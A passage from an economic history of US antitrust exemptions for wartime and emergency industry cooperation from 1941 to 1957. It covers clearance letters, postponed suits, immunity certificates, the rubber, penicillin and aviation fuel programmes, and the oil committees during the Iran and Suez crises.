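Jackson promised not to bring criminal charges against firms that followed such requests in good faith. He kept the right to seek an injunction against any practice that proved to be against the public interest, if the firms persisted after a warning. He also wrote that firms acting under public direction and for public ends did not violate the antitrust laws, but that was only his opinion, and a customer who sued could ask a judge to reject it.

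Officials used the procedure both to cut and to expand production. They arranged reductions in car output, some kinds of sheet steel and paper mills' use of chlorine. They also arranged for aircraft makers to license patents to one another and other industries to produce more heat-resistant brick and pulp for explosives.

In October 1941 Jackson's successor, Francis Biddle, extended the rules to small manufacturers that wanted to pool their workshops and bid together for a defence contract. They could hold talks only at the written request of the Office of Production Management, and could act only within a plan that the office had approved and submitted to the Justice Department. Small firms formed pools in Queens, St Louis and Toledo, among other places, and the makers of household washing machines used the same procedure to convert their whole industry to war work.

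Baruch had recommended a system closer to that of 1917, with industry committees dealing with prices and allocating materials. O'Brian and Jackson gave the committees much less power. Businessmen were still nervous about the head of the Antitrust Division, Thurman Arnold. Time reported in 1941 that many a manufacturer who tried to cooperate "imagined Arnold's hot breath on his neck".

After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the government relied more on binding orders, which raised no antitrust question. It had asked carmakers to build fewer cars, for example, and now ordered them to stop. Hamilton still saw a use for informal arrangements, because they let officials try out cooperation before committing to a rigid regulation.

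### The postponed lawsuits

Arnold believed that antitrust cases could increase war production. In *The Antitrust Laws in the Present Emergency*, a speech to California lawyers, Arnold (1941) called the Sherman Act the government's main instrument for removing restraints on the production and distribution of goods. His division had found agreements that restricted the output of aluminium, magnesium, machine tools and military optical instruments. In several industries, American companies had divided world markets with German ones. Hamilton cited Britain as a warning. The British government had recruited its wartime controllers from the industries they were to control, and in June 1940 *The Economist* blamed this system for a "startling inadequacy of production", especially of tanks and aircraft.

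The War and Navy Departments replied that investigations and trials were interfering with the manufacture of munitions. They complained to Roosevelt, and on 20 March 1942 Biddle, Arnold and the two military secretaries agreed on a procedure for postponing cases. Biddle and the relevant secretary would consider whether each case would seriously interfere with the war. If they agreed that it would not, the case went ahead. If they disagreed, the secretary could halt it with a letter saying that it would interfere, and Biddle could only appeal to the President.

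Under the agreement's safeguards, the government would announce each decision publicly and would not postpone any case of actual fraud against itself. The four officials planned to ask Congress to extend the time limit for prosecutions, so that no company could escape by waiting. Roosevelt approved, saying that production had to come first, as Time reported. But he insisted that companies must not use the war as "a means of avoiding just penalties".

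Jackson's letter protected firms for what they did at the government's request. The postponements could also protect them for conduct unrelated to the war effort, including conduct from before the war. A company benefited because the military needed its factories, even if its agreements with competitors had not helped war production.

Arnold had objected to suspending cases, warning that it would be "in effect a license" for defence contractors to destroy independent businesses and keep control of their markets after the war. But in a 1942 article he accepted that his division should consult the responsible war agency before it prosecuted anyone. O'Keefe finds that he agreed to the new procedure in public, though with some reluctance, and that the military went on to veto case after case.

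In 1952, Corwin Edwards of the Federal Trade Commission published a count of 33 cases and two investigations that the government had postponed. They involved some of the country's largest companies and some of the most serious alleged violations. Edwards thought the delay had put the government's chances of winning at risk, because memories would fade and some witnesses would die. Extending the time limit could not solve that problem.

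The journalist I. F. Stone counted 21 postponed cases in 1943, including five against the chemical company du Pont and two against General Electric. All but one were criminal cases, and prosecutors had already obtained indictments in 19. Stone accused the bankers and corporate lawyers who staffed the military departments of protecting their friends and former clients. He was a hostile observer, and the departments had an obvious honest reason to put output first. But the procedure gave more say to officials whose job was to obtain weapons and who had little reason to think about postwar competition.

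The military departments also began to stop cases before a grand jury could consider them. When Arnold's staff drafted charges against two freight associations, the departments would let them prosecute only labour leaders and others accused of using a strike to force a trucking company to raise its rates. Biddle and Arnold refused to proceed on those terms. In 1943 Arnold tried to prosecute the railways for fixing prices and to indict Averell Harriman, the chairman of the Union Pacific. The administration stopped that case too, citing national defence, and Arnold resigned.

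The Justice Department still brought some antitrust cases during the war, even about a year after Arnold had left. In January 1944 it filed a civil suit accusing du Pont, Remington Arms and Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries of running an international cartel, according to the Press Association's *Suit Filed*. Time reported that in August the department sued 47 western railways for conspiring to prevent competitive cuts in freight rates.

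The government began to revive the suspended suits on 14 December 1944, according to the chronology in the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945). O'Keefe quotes an Antitrust Division lawyer who gives a later date, June 1945, and says the Division then brought "a lot of cases" about cartels and price fixing. He joined the Division several years after these events, so the Board's date is probably more reliable. Either way, the postponements were temporary, as Roosevelt had promised.

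### Immunity by certificate

Jackson's letter and the postponements did not stop private suits. Congress addressed this on 11 June 1942 in Section 12 of the Small Business Mobilization Act (U.S. Congress, 1942).

Section 12 required the chairman of the War Production Board, Donald Nelson, to first request or approve the firms' conduct in writing. After consulting the Attorney General, he could certify that the conduct was "requisite to the prosecution of the war". Nobody could then bring a prosecution or civil suit over it under the federal antitrust laws or the Federal Trade Commission Act. Section 12 did not mention state antitrust laws. It covered failures to act as well as acts, so a certificate could protect competitors that had all agreed to stop making a product.

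Section 12 gave the final decision to the agency responsible for production, so the Attorney General could argue against a certificate but could not refuse it. Earlier, under Jackson's letter, the Justice Department had to approve the general plan before officials asked firms to act. Congress relied on publicity to prevent abuse, requiring the Attorney General to publish every certificate in the *Federal Register* and report to Congress at least once every 120 days. But he had to publish the details of the plan behind a certificate only if he thought this was in the public interest.

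Nelson could withdraw a certificate at any time, but firms kept their protection for what they had already done. They also kept it when Section 12 ended. Congress had meant the section to lapse six months after the war, and the U.S. Code's *Small Business Mobilization Act* (2012) records its repeal in July 1947.

Much of the wartime cooperation needed no certificate, because firms were obeying binding orders or only giving advice under Jackson's letter. Earlier in 1942, Congress had also given immunity to firms that complied in good faith with price regulations or with voluntary agreements they had made with the price administrator on maximum prices.

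### The committees at work

The number of industry committees grew quickly. The War Production Board had about 500 by January 1943. In 1944 it had 1,009 at some point during the year. These committees held 1,328 formal meetings, and 773 of them were still active at the end of the year.

A government official chaired each committee and proposed its members, who had to be reasonably representative of the industry's products, regions and sizes of firm. The official normally set the agenda, although any three members could propose one and ask for a meeting. Someone took minutes or a full transcript, and the Board sent copies to every company in the industry. A small firm that had not attended could therefore learn what its larger competitors had told the government, and so could those competitors themselves.

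Members could meet without an official only to prepare information or advice the Board had requested. In April 1943 O'Brian, by then the Board's general counsel, told its staff to follow these rules scrupulously. He reminded them that companies had faced prosecution after the First World War for cooperating with government agencies without any such agreement, and said that careless officials could expose firms to the same danger.

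The Army's integration committees each brought together the manufacturers of one kind of weapon or part to coordinate their work as well as give advice. The first began in March 1942, when the Army called in the seven main contractors for carbines (light rifles). The contractors worked on common production and inspection methods and joint buying of alloy steel, and looked for ways to share materials and machine tools. By June 1943 there were 131 integration committees, 75 of them for ammunition.

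These committees officially left policy to the Army, but they could move materials and parts between companies. The government exempted them from its allocation rules so that they could carry out their decisions. Analytic Sciences admits that it is hard to distinguish help between companies from policy. The risk of a cartel was probably smaller than in an ordinary market, because the Army was the only customer, decided how many carbines it wanted and could count them on delivery.

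The Army's head of ordnance said the committees had produced thousands more weapons than the plants could have made separately. The Army's official history called them one of the most successful ways to break bottlenecks. Both judgments come from the organisation that ran the committees, and neither compares the plants with similar ones that worked alone. Still, it is plausible that the committees helped, because a factory with spare barrels but no triggers could trade with one that had the opposite shortage, and rifles could be finished at once.

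The rules for advisory committees were hard to enforce. *Antitrust Laws in National Emergency* (Abrams, 1952) describes the trouble enforcing similar rules that the Justice Department issued in October 1950, during the Korean War. By March 1951, companies had complained that some committees were meeting without a government chairman, that industry was drawing up agendas and that many committees were making decisions for officials. In September 1951, the Department sent the agencies a list of eighteen improper practices that a congressional investigation had uncovered.

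### War contracts and big business

Fifty-six companies held almost three-quarters of the value of the Army's and Navy's supply contracts by July 1941, while several thousand others shared the rest. Hamilton feared that these large firms could use their new power to eliminate smaller competitors or restrict their output. Taxes could recover excess profits and price ceilings could protect buyers, but he thought only antitrust enforcement could protect independent producers.

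The antitrust exemptions cannot have caused much of this concentration, which already existed in July 1941, when Jackson's letter was only three months old and the postponements and Section 12 did not yet exist. Military purchasing is a better explanation. An officer who needed thousands of trucks quickly would naturally go to a company that already had large factories and experienced engineers.

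To spread the work more widely, Congress also created the Smaller War Plants Corporation in the 1942 act that contained Section 12. The Corporation could lend to small firms, or take a government contract itself and divide it among them. Congress acknowledged in the act that small plants often had higher costs and that the government might have to pay them more. The Corporation had $150 million in capital, about a quarter of 1 per cent of the value of US munitions production in 1944. It could lend the same money more than once, but it was still very small compared with the programme it was meant to influence.

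A company's share of contracts could differ from its share of the work, because large contractors passed many orders on to others. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, the 82 remaining integration committees linked more than 1,500 contractors with 10,000 subcontractors. A company's share of contracts could also differ from its share of the market after the war. A firm that made most of the country's tanks kept little market power once the Army stopped buying them, although it might still have the profits, the machinery and what its engineers had learned.

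In at least one industry, the war brought in new competitors. Alcoa had been the only American producer of new aluminium, but the government helped to finance others, a policy that Arnold supported. By the time of the Korean War there were three producers, though a court ruled in 1950 that the industry was not yet competitive. The government had shown that it could use war spending to reduce a company's dominance as well as to increase it.

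Analytic Sciences reports that after 1945 many people believed mobilisation had concentrated economic power, though critics did not specifically blame the committees. Abrams, who worked in the Antitrust Division, thought that heavy military buying and government controls contained "the seeds of concentration". In 1950 Congress passed a new law for the Korean War, under which companies could cooperate with the law's protection only if the Attorney General approved their agreement. Section 12 had withheld that power from him.

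## Shared production programmes: synthetic rubber, penicillin and aviation fuel

In three wartime programmes, American companies shared what they would normally have kept from competitors. Rubber companies pooled patents, drug firms exchanged some of their findings on penicillin, and oil refiners swapped the ingredients of aviation fuel. Output rose enormously in all three programmes. But the government was also paying for plants, buying the product and allocating scarce materials, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from cooperation.

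### Standard Oil and I.G. Farben

Rubber was the most urgent problem. Japan's conquest of Southeast Asia early in 1942 cut off 97 per cent of the United States' natural rubber (Field, *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine*, 2025). American factories made barely 8,000 tonnes of synthetic rubber in 1941, most of it unsuitable for tyres, according to ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008).

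The best substitute was a German invention, Buna S, which combined about three parts of a gas called butadiene with one part of styrene. American companies already sold styrene, but they had almost no experience making butadiene.

Standard Oil of New Jersey acquired American rights to Buna S through a cartel. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo 1959), a study for a Senate subcommittee, traces the cartel to agreements of the late 1920s with I.G. Farben, the German chemical combine. Standard agreed to stay out of chemicals in return for I.G. staying out of oil except in Germany. Standard also gave I.G. about 2 per cent of its stock, worth some $35 million according to the Polymer Science Learning Center. A joint company, Jasco, handled processes for making chemicals from oil. Whichever partner invented a process took five-eighths of the rights to it, and the other took the rest.

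I.G. gained more from the exchange than Standard did. O'Keefe recounts that Standard gave I.G. the process for butyl, another synthetic rubber, while the German government refused to let I.G. explain how to make Buna. When war broke out in 1939, the partners divided their patents by territory, and Standard took the United States and the British and French empires. Standard then owned the patents but lacked the practical knowledge to run a factory.

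Standard then proposed an American rubber company in which it would hold 51 per cent and tyre makers could buy shares. It did not want the tyre makers in control, because they might use synthetic rubber only as a threat to bargain down the price of natural rubber. By April 1940 this plan and a later licensing scheme had both collapsed over fears of an antitrust challenge. Antitrust law may therefore have caused some delay, but the government itself caused a longer one. Jesse Jones, who controlled federal lending, cancelled a larger programme in February 1941 because he thought it a waste of money. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, nobody had started building any of the programme's butadiene plants.

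Twelve days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the American owners of synthetic rubber patents pooled them in Rubber Reserve, a government company. Time magazine gave much of the credit to pressure from the Justice Department, which was therefore unlikely to challenge the pool.

In March 1942 the Department also settled its antitrust case against Standard with a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept. Standard had to end its relations with I.G., and until the war ended, the companies that held the patents had to license them royalty-free to anyone who asked. Ten individual defendants pleaded guilty to criminal charges and were fined $5,000 each.

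The decree probably contributed less to the programme's growth than a 1946 history that O'Keefe quotes suggests. That history credits the growth to the programme's release from the cartel, but the owners had pooled their patents three months before the decree, and an American court could not make I.G. reveal what it had held back.

### Public plants and private processes

Planned synthetic rubber capacity rose from 40,000 long tons a year in May 1941 to 805,000 in the first half of 1942, according to Hucks (1947), who worked for Rubber Reserve. The government eventually paid about $700 million for 51 plants. It owned the plants and paid private companies their costs plus a fixed fee to run them.

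Standard and the four largest tyre companies formed a committee to exchange information on turning butadiene and styrene into rubber. Solo thought the exchange worked well enough among five firms. Many more companies made the ingredients, and their information had to pass through one technical adviser, Edward Weidlein, who also directed a research institute in Pittsburgh, advised Rubber Reserve and mediated patent disputes. A company could request only data that it already knew a competitor had, and it had to justify each request. Newcomers were at the greatest disadvantage because they knew least about what the others had.

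The payment system further discouraged producers from adopting rivals' processes. Rubber Reserve paid butadiene producers a flat royalty of an eighth of a cent a pound, which each producer had to share with the owners of any patents it used. Suppose a plant makes 100 million pounds a year by its operator's own process, and the operator keeps the whole royalty of $125,000. A rival's process would cut costs by half a cent a pound, or $500,000 a year. But the government pays the costs, so it would receive all the savings, while the operator would have to share its royalty with the rival.

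The government also left most technical choices to the companies. Solo found that each company's engineers preferred its own process. Standard's plan relied on butadiene from petroleum, although Russia had long made it from alcohol. Jones, who was responsible for the programme, told investigators he had thought drinking was the only use for alcohol.

Senators from farming states wanted to sell surplus grain, so they pressed for butadiene to be made from alcohol. In May 1942 the War Production Board raised alcohol's share to 220,000 tons of a planned 800,000. The alcohol plants were simpler to build and run, and they produced most of the butadiene when it was needed most.

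| Year | Butadiene from alcohol (short tons) | Butadiene from petroleum (short tons) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 129,685 | 27,750 | 157,435 |
| 1944 | 361,731 | 195,874 | 557,605 |

In 1945 the total reached 575,482 tons, enough for about 725,000 long tons of rubber. But the government had expected the crisis to come in 1943, when the country made only 217,235 tons of synthetic rubber of all kinds, little more than a third of what a committee Roosevelt appointed had called for. Field argues that the shortage was one reason the Allies could not have invaded France in 1943.

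Thurman Arnold suspected that officials with ties to Standard were keeping outsiders away. Solo found no conspiracy and thought the large companies dominated the programme because they had created it while the government did nothing. Their petroleum process also proved cheaper in the long run. The farm senators also had their own interests, but they forced officials to consider a process that the insiders had left out.

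### What the rubber pool did for invention

Government support for rubber research continued after the war and had cost about $41 million by 1952. Industrial companies received $24 million of this, and universities received most of the rest. Solo concluded that the research produced very little. Officials credited it with two major advances, "cold rubber" for longer-lasting tyre treads and a cheaper rubber extended with oil, but Solo traced both to companies outside the programme.

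The tyre maker B.F. Goodrich held nine patents on a cold rubber process before the war and put them into the pool. During the war the country lacked the refrigeration machinery to use the process. Afterwards Goodrich's researchers had little interest in developing it, because their government contract left the company no way to profit. Phillips Petroleum, which had no such contract and hoped to enter the rubber business, took up German work on the process and built a pilot plant. The government adopted the process only in 1949.

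This comparison is suggestive, but the companies outside the programme may have stayed out because they already had promising ideas. Phillips also learned of the German work from reports that research teams had brought home and circulated, so it benefited from shared knowledge too. Morris (2017), in a history of the research programme, concludes, much as Solo does, that such programmes are much better at improving existing products than at creating new ones. That made the programme a reasonable choice when the country needed tyres within two years, but a worse one in 1950.

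The agreements to share patents and information ended between 1946 and 1952, and the government sold most of the remaining plants in 1955. All but one of the plants that made general-purpose rubber received only one bid each, from the company or companies already running the plant. No tyre company bid for a plant that another tyre company operated.

The commission that sold the plants reported receiving about 99 per cent of their estimated replacement cost, after depreciation. Solo doubted that anyone could know their full value with so little bidding. Operators had spent years adapting the plants to their own patents, which put off other buyers. Canada avoided this problem by turning its wartime plant into a public company that hired its own staff and competed for customers.

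### Penicillin

Nobody held a patent on penicillin itself. Howard Florey and Norman Heatley of Oxford brought the mould and their methods to the United States in the summer of 1941, hoping American companies could make the drug in quantity. The companies needed better strains of the mould and a way to grow it in large tanks instead of thousands of bottles.

Much of this knowledge came from public research. The Department of Agriculture's laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, found that a by-product of making cornstarch greatly increased penicillin yields, and later found a more productive strain on a mouldy cantaloupe. University scientists then bred even better ones. The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* names five companies that joined the wartime research: Abbott, Lederle, Merck, Pfizer and Squibb.

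The federal Committee on Medical Research, under the pharmacologist Alfred Newton Richards, coordinated the exchange. Each company did its own research and reported its progress to the committee, which could pass the findings on if the company agreed. A firm could therefore discuss the biology of the mould with its competitors without disclosing how it ran its tanks. Merck and Squibb made a closer agreement early in 1942, and Pfizer joined that autumn.

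*Production of Penicillin*, a letter to a medical journal, recalls that the partnership "set aside commercialism, patents, and antitrust law". The wartime clearance system did give companies some legal protection, but they did not set commerce aside entirely. In Britain, a member of Parliament described public unease that the government had granted a monopoly on the drug (Hansard, 1944).

The War Production Board took charge of expanding penicillin output in 1943. It chose 21 companies and gave them first claim on building materials, according to NDHI's *Medical Innovation*. Most of them built plants with their own money, helped by generous tax treatment, and the government financed a few others. The government also took nearly all their output, mainly for the armed forces.

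American companies made about 21 billion units of penicillin in 1943, 1.7 trillion in 1944 and 6.8 trillion in 1945. Medicines Law & Policy's *Ensuring IP rights aren't a barrier to scaling up* (2021) puts monthly output at 100 billion units at the time of the Normandy landings and 650 billion a year later. The price of 100,000 units fell from about $20 in 1943 to less than ten cents by 1949. Much of that fall came after the government had stopped controlling supplies, when many firms were competing to sell the drug and none had exclusive rights to it.

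Companies could earn more from antibiotics they could patent. In 1958 the Federal Trade Commission accused five of them, including Pfizer, Squibb and Lederle's parent, American Cyanamid, of fixing the price of one such drug, tetracycline. *Patents in the Antibiotic Industry* (Costello, 1966) used papers from that case to study how patents affected competition. In a separate criminal case, a jury convicted Pfizer, American Cyanamid and Bristol-Myers in 1967. An appeals court overturned the verdict, and the companies were acquitted in 1973.

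Three of the five accused companies had worked together on penicillin, but this is weak evidence that the wartime meetings taught them to collude, because the same companies had let the price of penicillin fall by more than 99 per cent. The patents on tetracycline, which kept out most competitors, better explain its high price.

### Aviation fuel

Military aircraft needed 100-octane petrol, which let their engines run at higher compression and produce more power. Refiners made it by blending high-quality petrol with components such as iso-octane. Few refineries could make all the components in the right proportions, so one might have too much of a component that another lacked.

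Suppose the fuel needs three barrels of base petrol for each barrel of a special component. One refinery has 6,000 barrels of base and 1,000 of the component, and another has 3,000 and 2,000. Alone, each can blend 4,000 barrels of fuel, for a total of 8,000. If they pool their supplies, they can blend 12,000 barrels without building anything.

Harold Ickes, whose letters had failed to protect the oil companies in the Socony-Vacuum case, was in charge of arranging such exchanges. He became petroleum coordinator in 1941 and head of the new Petroleum Administration for War in December 1942. His deputy, Ralph Davies, came from Standard Oil of California, and many of the staff from other oil companies. The Petroleum Industry War Council, made up of oil executives, advised the agency, and industry committees worked out which refineries should send components to which others.

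Time reported in 1941 that oil was the second industry, after steel, to form a committee with the Justice Department's assurance. Ickes now issued formal recommendations and orders, so refiners had the written requests that the gasoline buyers of 1935 had lacked. Production of 100-octane fuel rose from roughly 40,000 barrels a day at the end of 1941 to more than 500,000 in 1945. Oil companies paid for and owned most of the new plants, but many had government contracts that guaranteed a buyer.

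The fuel and rubber programmes competed for butylene, a refinery gas, and for the same valves, pumps and engineers. Roosevelt's rubber committee had thought good administration could prevent a serious conflict, but in February 1943 the Rubber Director cut back the rubber programme's petroleum plants to protect aviation fuel. In the summer of 1944 the government diverted more butylene to fuel because aircraft were flying more missions over Europe than it had forecast. Rubber production could withstand the loss because the alcohol plants were running far above their planned capacity. Companies could coordinate within each programme, but only the government could decide whether the country needed tyres or fuel more.

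### How much cooperation contributed

A company with a guaranteed buyer and first claim on steel would have expanded a good deal without any help from its rivals. Government funding and an agreement to exchange information were not enough to ensure high output, and the choice of process mattered more. All the butadiene plants had both, but the alcohol plants at times ran at twice their rated capacity, while the plant that Phillips operated never exceeded 60 per cent in 1944.

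The patent pool still saved time, because Rubber Reserve could put a company to work in a new plant without first negotiating with every patent owner. The government could have seized the patents and let the owners sue for compensation, but Solo thought the owners would have resisted strongly.

Public money could also have secured rubber without cooperation among American firms. By Field's estimate, buying and storing enough natural rubber before the war to replace the programme's entire output would have cost about $780 million. Building and running the synthetic plants cost more than $2 billion. He assumes growers would have sold another 1.3 million tons at about 20 cents a pound, which is uncertain, although they had spare capacity.

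Public research probably deserves more credit for penicillin than exchanges between companies do. A government laboratory can give every firm the same strain of mould without any agreement between competitors, so this kind of help raises few antitrust problems. Sharing also did not guarantee success. Hundreds of American and British chemists pooled their work on making penicillin synthetically, but the wartime supply came from fermentation.

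Monthly records from individual plants could separate these influences better. If yields rose soon after a company received a rival's method, but not at similar plants with the same public support, historians could credit the increase to cooperation. They would also need to know why some companies received the method first, since officials may have favoured those already doing well.

The case for cooperation is strongest in aviation fuel, because swapping components could increase output immediately. Researchers could measure the increase by using shipping records to compare what each refinery blended with what it could have made from its own stocks. The Petroleum Administration for War closed in 1946, but oil executives continued to advise the government through a new council. In 1951, when a dispute with Iran threatened Europe's oil supply, officials again asked the companies to work together.

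## Oil companies' emergency committees, 1951–1960

American oil companies twice pooled ships and supplies in the 1950s to keep fuel reaching Europe, first after Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951 and again after Egypt blocked the Suez Canal in 1956. They acted under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950 for the Korean War. In the same decade, the Justice Department sued five of the largest American oil companies as members of an international cartel and prosecuted 29 companies for raising prices after Suez.

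### The power Congress created in 1950

The Act let President Harry Truman requisition equipment, control wages and prices, and make firms put military contracts first, according to Bell's *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, an Army War College history.

Section 708 let the President encourage companies to make voluntary agreements that served the Act's purposes. If he requested an action under an agreement and found it "in the public interest as contributing to the national defense", that action did not violate the antitrust laws. The section's original wording, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, gave this immunity to any "act or omission to act", as wartime certificates had.

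The Attorney General had to approve each agreement, but Analytic Sciences found that the Act gave him no test for weighing defence needs against harm to competition. The Justice Department accepted the sponsoring agency's judgement that the country needed an agreement. It asked only whether the firms would carry out the agreement in the way least harmful to competition, and usually settled its objections before the agency formally submitted a draft.

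The Attorney General also required, as safeguards, that each committee keep complete minutes and that a full-time federal official chair it, call its meetings and make the final decisions. The law left such rules to the Attorney General and the sponsoring agency until Congress rewrote it in 1975, as the Justice Department noted in a letter included in Cannon's *Enrolled Bill S. 1537* (1975), a White House file on the rewrite.

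The government approved 24 agreements by October 1951 and 77 during the Korean War period. Most helped weapons makers share designs and parts. One that began in January 1951 divided military fuel cargoes among tanker owners in proportion to the tonnage they controlled, so no owner could use the war to take a rival's commercial customers.

The Attorney General later reported that this scheme had met all the government's needs and saved it a substantial sum. But 99 per cent of the industry had joined, and he worried about competitors continuing to meet when they had nothing left to allocate. In 1958 officials put the agreement on standby, so the owners could meet only in an emergency.

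### Replacing Iran's oil

In April 1951 workers went on strike at the Abadan refinery in Iran, closing it for several weeks. The refinery belonged to a British firm, the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. It was the largest in the eastern hemisphere outside the Soviet bloc and could make between 10 and 20 per cent of the world's aviation fuel.

Iran's parliament had approved the principle of nationalisation in March. On 28 April, the lower house passed a bill to carry it out, according to the *Application Instituting Proceedings* (1951), which Britain filed against Iran at the International Court of Justice.

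The Interior Department's Petroleum Administration for Defense, a Korean War counterpart of the Petroleum Administration for War, proposed a committee of American oil companies. The Attorney General approved the agreement on 25 June. He had objected to an industry chairman but gave way because of the emergency, so the committee lacked one of his usual safeguards.

The Foreign Petroleum Supply Committee had an executive committee and five subcommittees, all staffed by company representatives whom the government appointed. They gave officials figures showing where the world had too much oil and where it had too little. Officials then asked the committee for a plan of action, the detailed steps by which firms carry out a voluntary agreement.

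Officials approved the first plan on 2 August 1951. The companies would increase production and refining outside Iran, exchange supplies and pool their transport. Europe had the most urgent shortage. Supplying Europe meant redirecting Middle Eastern crude bound for American refineries, persuading state regulators to let American wells produce more, and exporting more refined fuel from the United States.

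According to Analytic Sciences, 33 million barrels of oil reached Europe under the plan. That averages about 80,000 barrels a day over the thirteen months before the Attorney General withdrew his approval in September 1952. This was useful in a shortage but small compared with the three million barrels a day that Europe was receiving five years later.

The plan also protected the companies' existing business. The historian David Painter argued that it filled the gap without disturbing established marketing and pricing patterns. Roy Prewitt of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went further, arguing that the American companies had worked with Shell and Anglo-Iranian to keep outsiders and independents from taking Anglo-Iranian's customers.

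A shortage normally gives smaller firms a chance to win customers from a supplier that cannot deliver. If the large companies jointly supply those customers, the smaller firms lose that chance. The plan could therefore have kept buyers supplied, as officials intended, and still have weakened competition.

The committee closed in January 1953, but the Defense Department wanted its statistics for military planning. A new agreement with stricter rules took effect that July. A government official had to attend every meeting, and the committee could recommend joint action only after the Secretary of the Interior had declared an emergency. From April 1954 to January 1955 the committee and its subcommittees met about once a week, mainly to supply figures to the military.

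### The cartel suit and the Iranian consortium

While the companies were replacing Iran's oil, the FTC's staff completed a report accusing several of them of belonging to a cartel. *Squabbling Sisters*, a study of the oil companies and Middle Eastern prices, notes that a Senate subcommittee released the report, *The International Petroleum Cartel*, in 1952. The staff described how seven companies, five of them American, controlled most of the oil outside the United States and the Soviet bloc and had made agreements that limited competition.

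One of these agreements had official approval. In the 1920s American companies wanted a share of Iraq's oil, and the State Department demanded an "open door" for them. To join the venture there, they had to sign the Red Line Agreement of 1928, in which the partners promised not to compete with one another anywhere in the former Ottoman Empire. Calouste Gulbenkian, who held 5 per cent of the venture, wrote that the open door had never been "so hermetically sealed". *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*, part of a Senate subcommittee's history, recounts that the State Department accepted the deal.

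The government had little foreign oil of its own. In 1943 Roosevelt's officials had tried to buy the American concession in Saudi Arabia, first all of it and then a one-third share, but the companies refused both offers.

Truman's administration began a criminal investigation of the cartel in 1952. The State, Defense and Interior Departments warned that a prosecution would harm American interests abroad, and in January 1953 Truman chose a civil case instead. The Justice Department filed it on 21 April 1953 against Standard Oil of New Jersey, Socony-Vacuum, Standard Oil of California, the Texas Company and Gulf.

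That August, a coup backed by the United States and Britain overthrew Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. The Mossadegh Project's *Divvying Up the Loot* recounts from government records that American officials expected his successor and the shah to resist any attempt to undo nationalisation, so Anglo-Iranian could not simply take back its old property. The American and British governments arranged for a consortium of foreign companies to run the industry and buy its oil, while Iran formally kept ownership.

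The US government wanted the five defendants to join the consortium, but they wanted protection from antitrust law first. In January 1954 Attorney General Herbert Brownell advised that the plan for joint production would not be unlawful, relying on the government's view that national security required it. Anglo-Iranian took 40 per cent of the consortium, Shell 14 per cent and a French company 6 per cent. The five American companies each took 8 per cent and later gave an eighth of their shares to smaller American firms.

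Like a clearance letter, Brownell's opinion did not bind the courts, but it made his own department's suit harder to win. The government could hardly ask a judge to condemn these companies' joint production in one country after arranging it in another. The consortium also involved the partners in decisions about output. The Petroleum Industry Research Foundation's *The Middle East* (1956) reports that they had set a figure of 23 million tons for Iran in 1956. Iran reached that figure by the end of October and kept producing, so it was evidently not a strict limit.

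Standard Oil of New Jersey denied the cartel charges. In November 1960 it accepted a consent judgment without a trial or any admission, according to Ryan's *Superseding Final Judgment*. The judgment restricted the company's future conduct, but no court decided whether it had taken part in a cartel.

### The Suez crisis

Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal on 26 July 1956. US officials wanted the oil companies to prepare together for a blockage, but in 1955 Congress had banned new voluntary agreements except among defence contractors making military goods. Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, had warned that the Cold War might last for decades and that "the Sherman Act should not be repealed by attrition".

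Because existing agreements could continue, officials created the Middle East Emergency Committee on 10 August as an arm of the Foreign Petroleum Supply Committee, although it would deal mostly with civilian fuel. Neither the Justice Department nor Congress seriously challenged this arrangement. Under the committee's plan, companies could lend, sell or exchange oil, change what their refineries made, and use one another's ships and storage tanks.

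Israel, Britain and France invaded Egypt at the end of October, and Egypt blocked the canal by sinking ships in it. Saboteurs in Syria wrecked three pumping stations on the pipeline that carried Iraqi oil to the Mediterranean. The Petroleum Industry Research Foundation, which worked for the industry, estimated the effect on Middle Eastern oil going west:

| Route | Normal barrels a day | Barrels a day after the closure |
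|---|---|---|
| By tanker, through the canal or round Africa | 1,500,000 | 700,000 |
| By pipeline to the Mediterranean | 850,000 | 350,000 |
| Total | 2,350,000 | 1,050,000 |

The Middle East could still produce the oil, but there were too few tankers to carry it. The voyage from Aden to London was 4,400 miles through the Suez Canal and 10,400 miles round the Cape of Good Hope, so a tanker on the longer route could deliver less than half as much oil a year.

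Companies could recover some of that capacity by trading cargoes. Suppose one company ships oil 12,000 miles from the Persian Gulf to New Jersey and another ships Texas oil 5,000 miles to England. If they swap customers, the Gulf oil travels 11,000 miles to England and the Texas oil only 2,000 miles to New Jersey. The total falls from 17,000 miles to 13,000, which frees nearly a quarter of the shipping. To find such trades among many companies, someone must know where all their ships and cargoes are, and that information would also be useful to a cartel.

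The plan was ready, but President Dwight Eisenhower's administration did not activate it for a month after the invasion. It opposed the attack on Egypt and wanted the invaders to leave. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957, Suez Crisis* files the documents on activating the plan under American efforts to obtain the invaders' withdrawal. In mid-November, the N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. To Help Europe Make Up Oil Loss* reported that the United States would probably activate the plan once a United Nations force had stabilised the area.

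By then Brownell had approved the plan for 15 companies, with some reluctance. He said it had features he "might well deem objectionable in other circumstances", but cited the shortage of tankers. Time's *Waves from Suez* (1956) reported that France had only enough oil for about two months. On 30 November the Director of Defense Mobilization finally asked the Interior Department to let the companies coordinate, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, *Oil Supplies*). Until then they had been helping individually.

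The companies could not lawfully coordinate until the government activated the plan, so the administration could use the delay to apply diplomatic pressure. Brownell's concerns about competition cannot explain the last two weeks of the delay, because he had already given his approval.

From November 1956 to March 1957, Europe received an average of 3,007,000 barrels of oil a day, more than 90 per cent of what it needed, according to Analytic Sciences. In December the Petroleum Industry Research Foundation had expected consumption to fall by 15 to 20 per cent. The companies coped with a Saudi ban on sales to Britain and France by sending Saudi oil to other European countries, which left more oil from elsewhere for the British and French.

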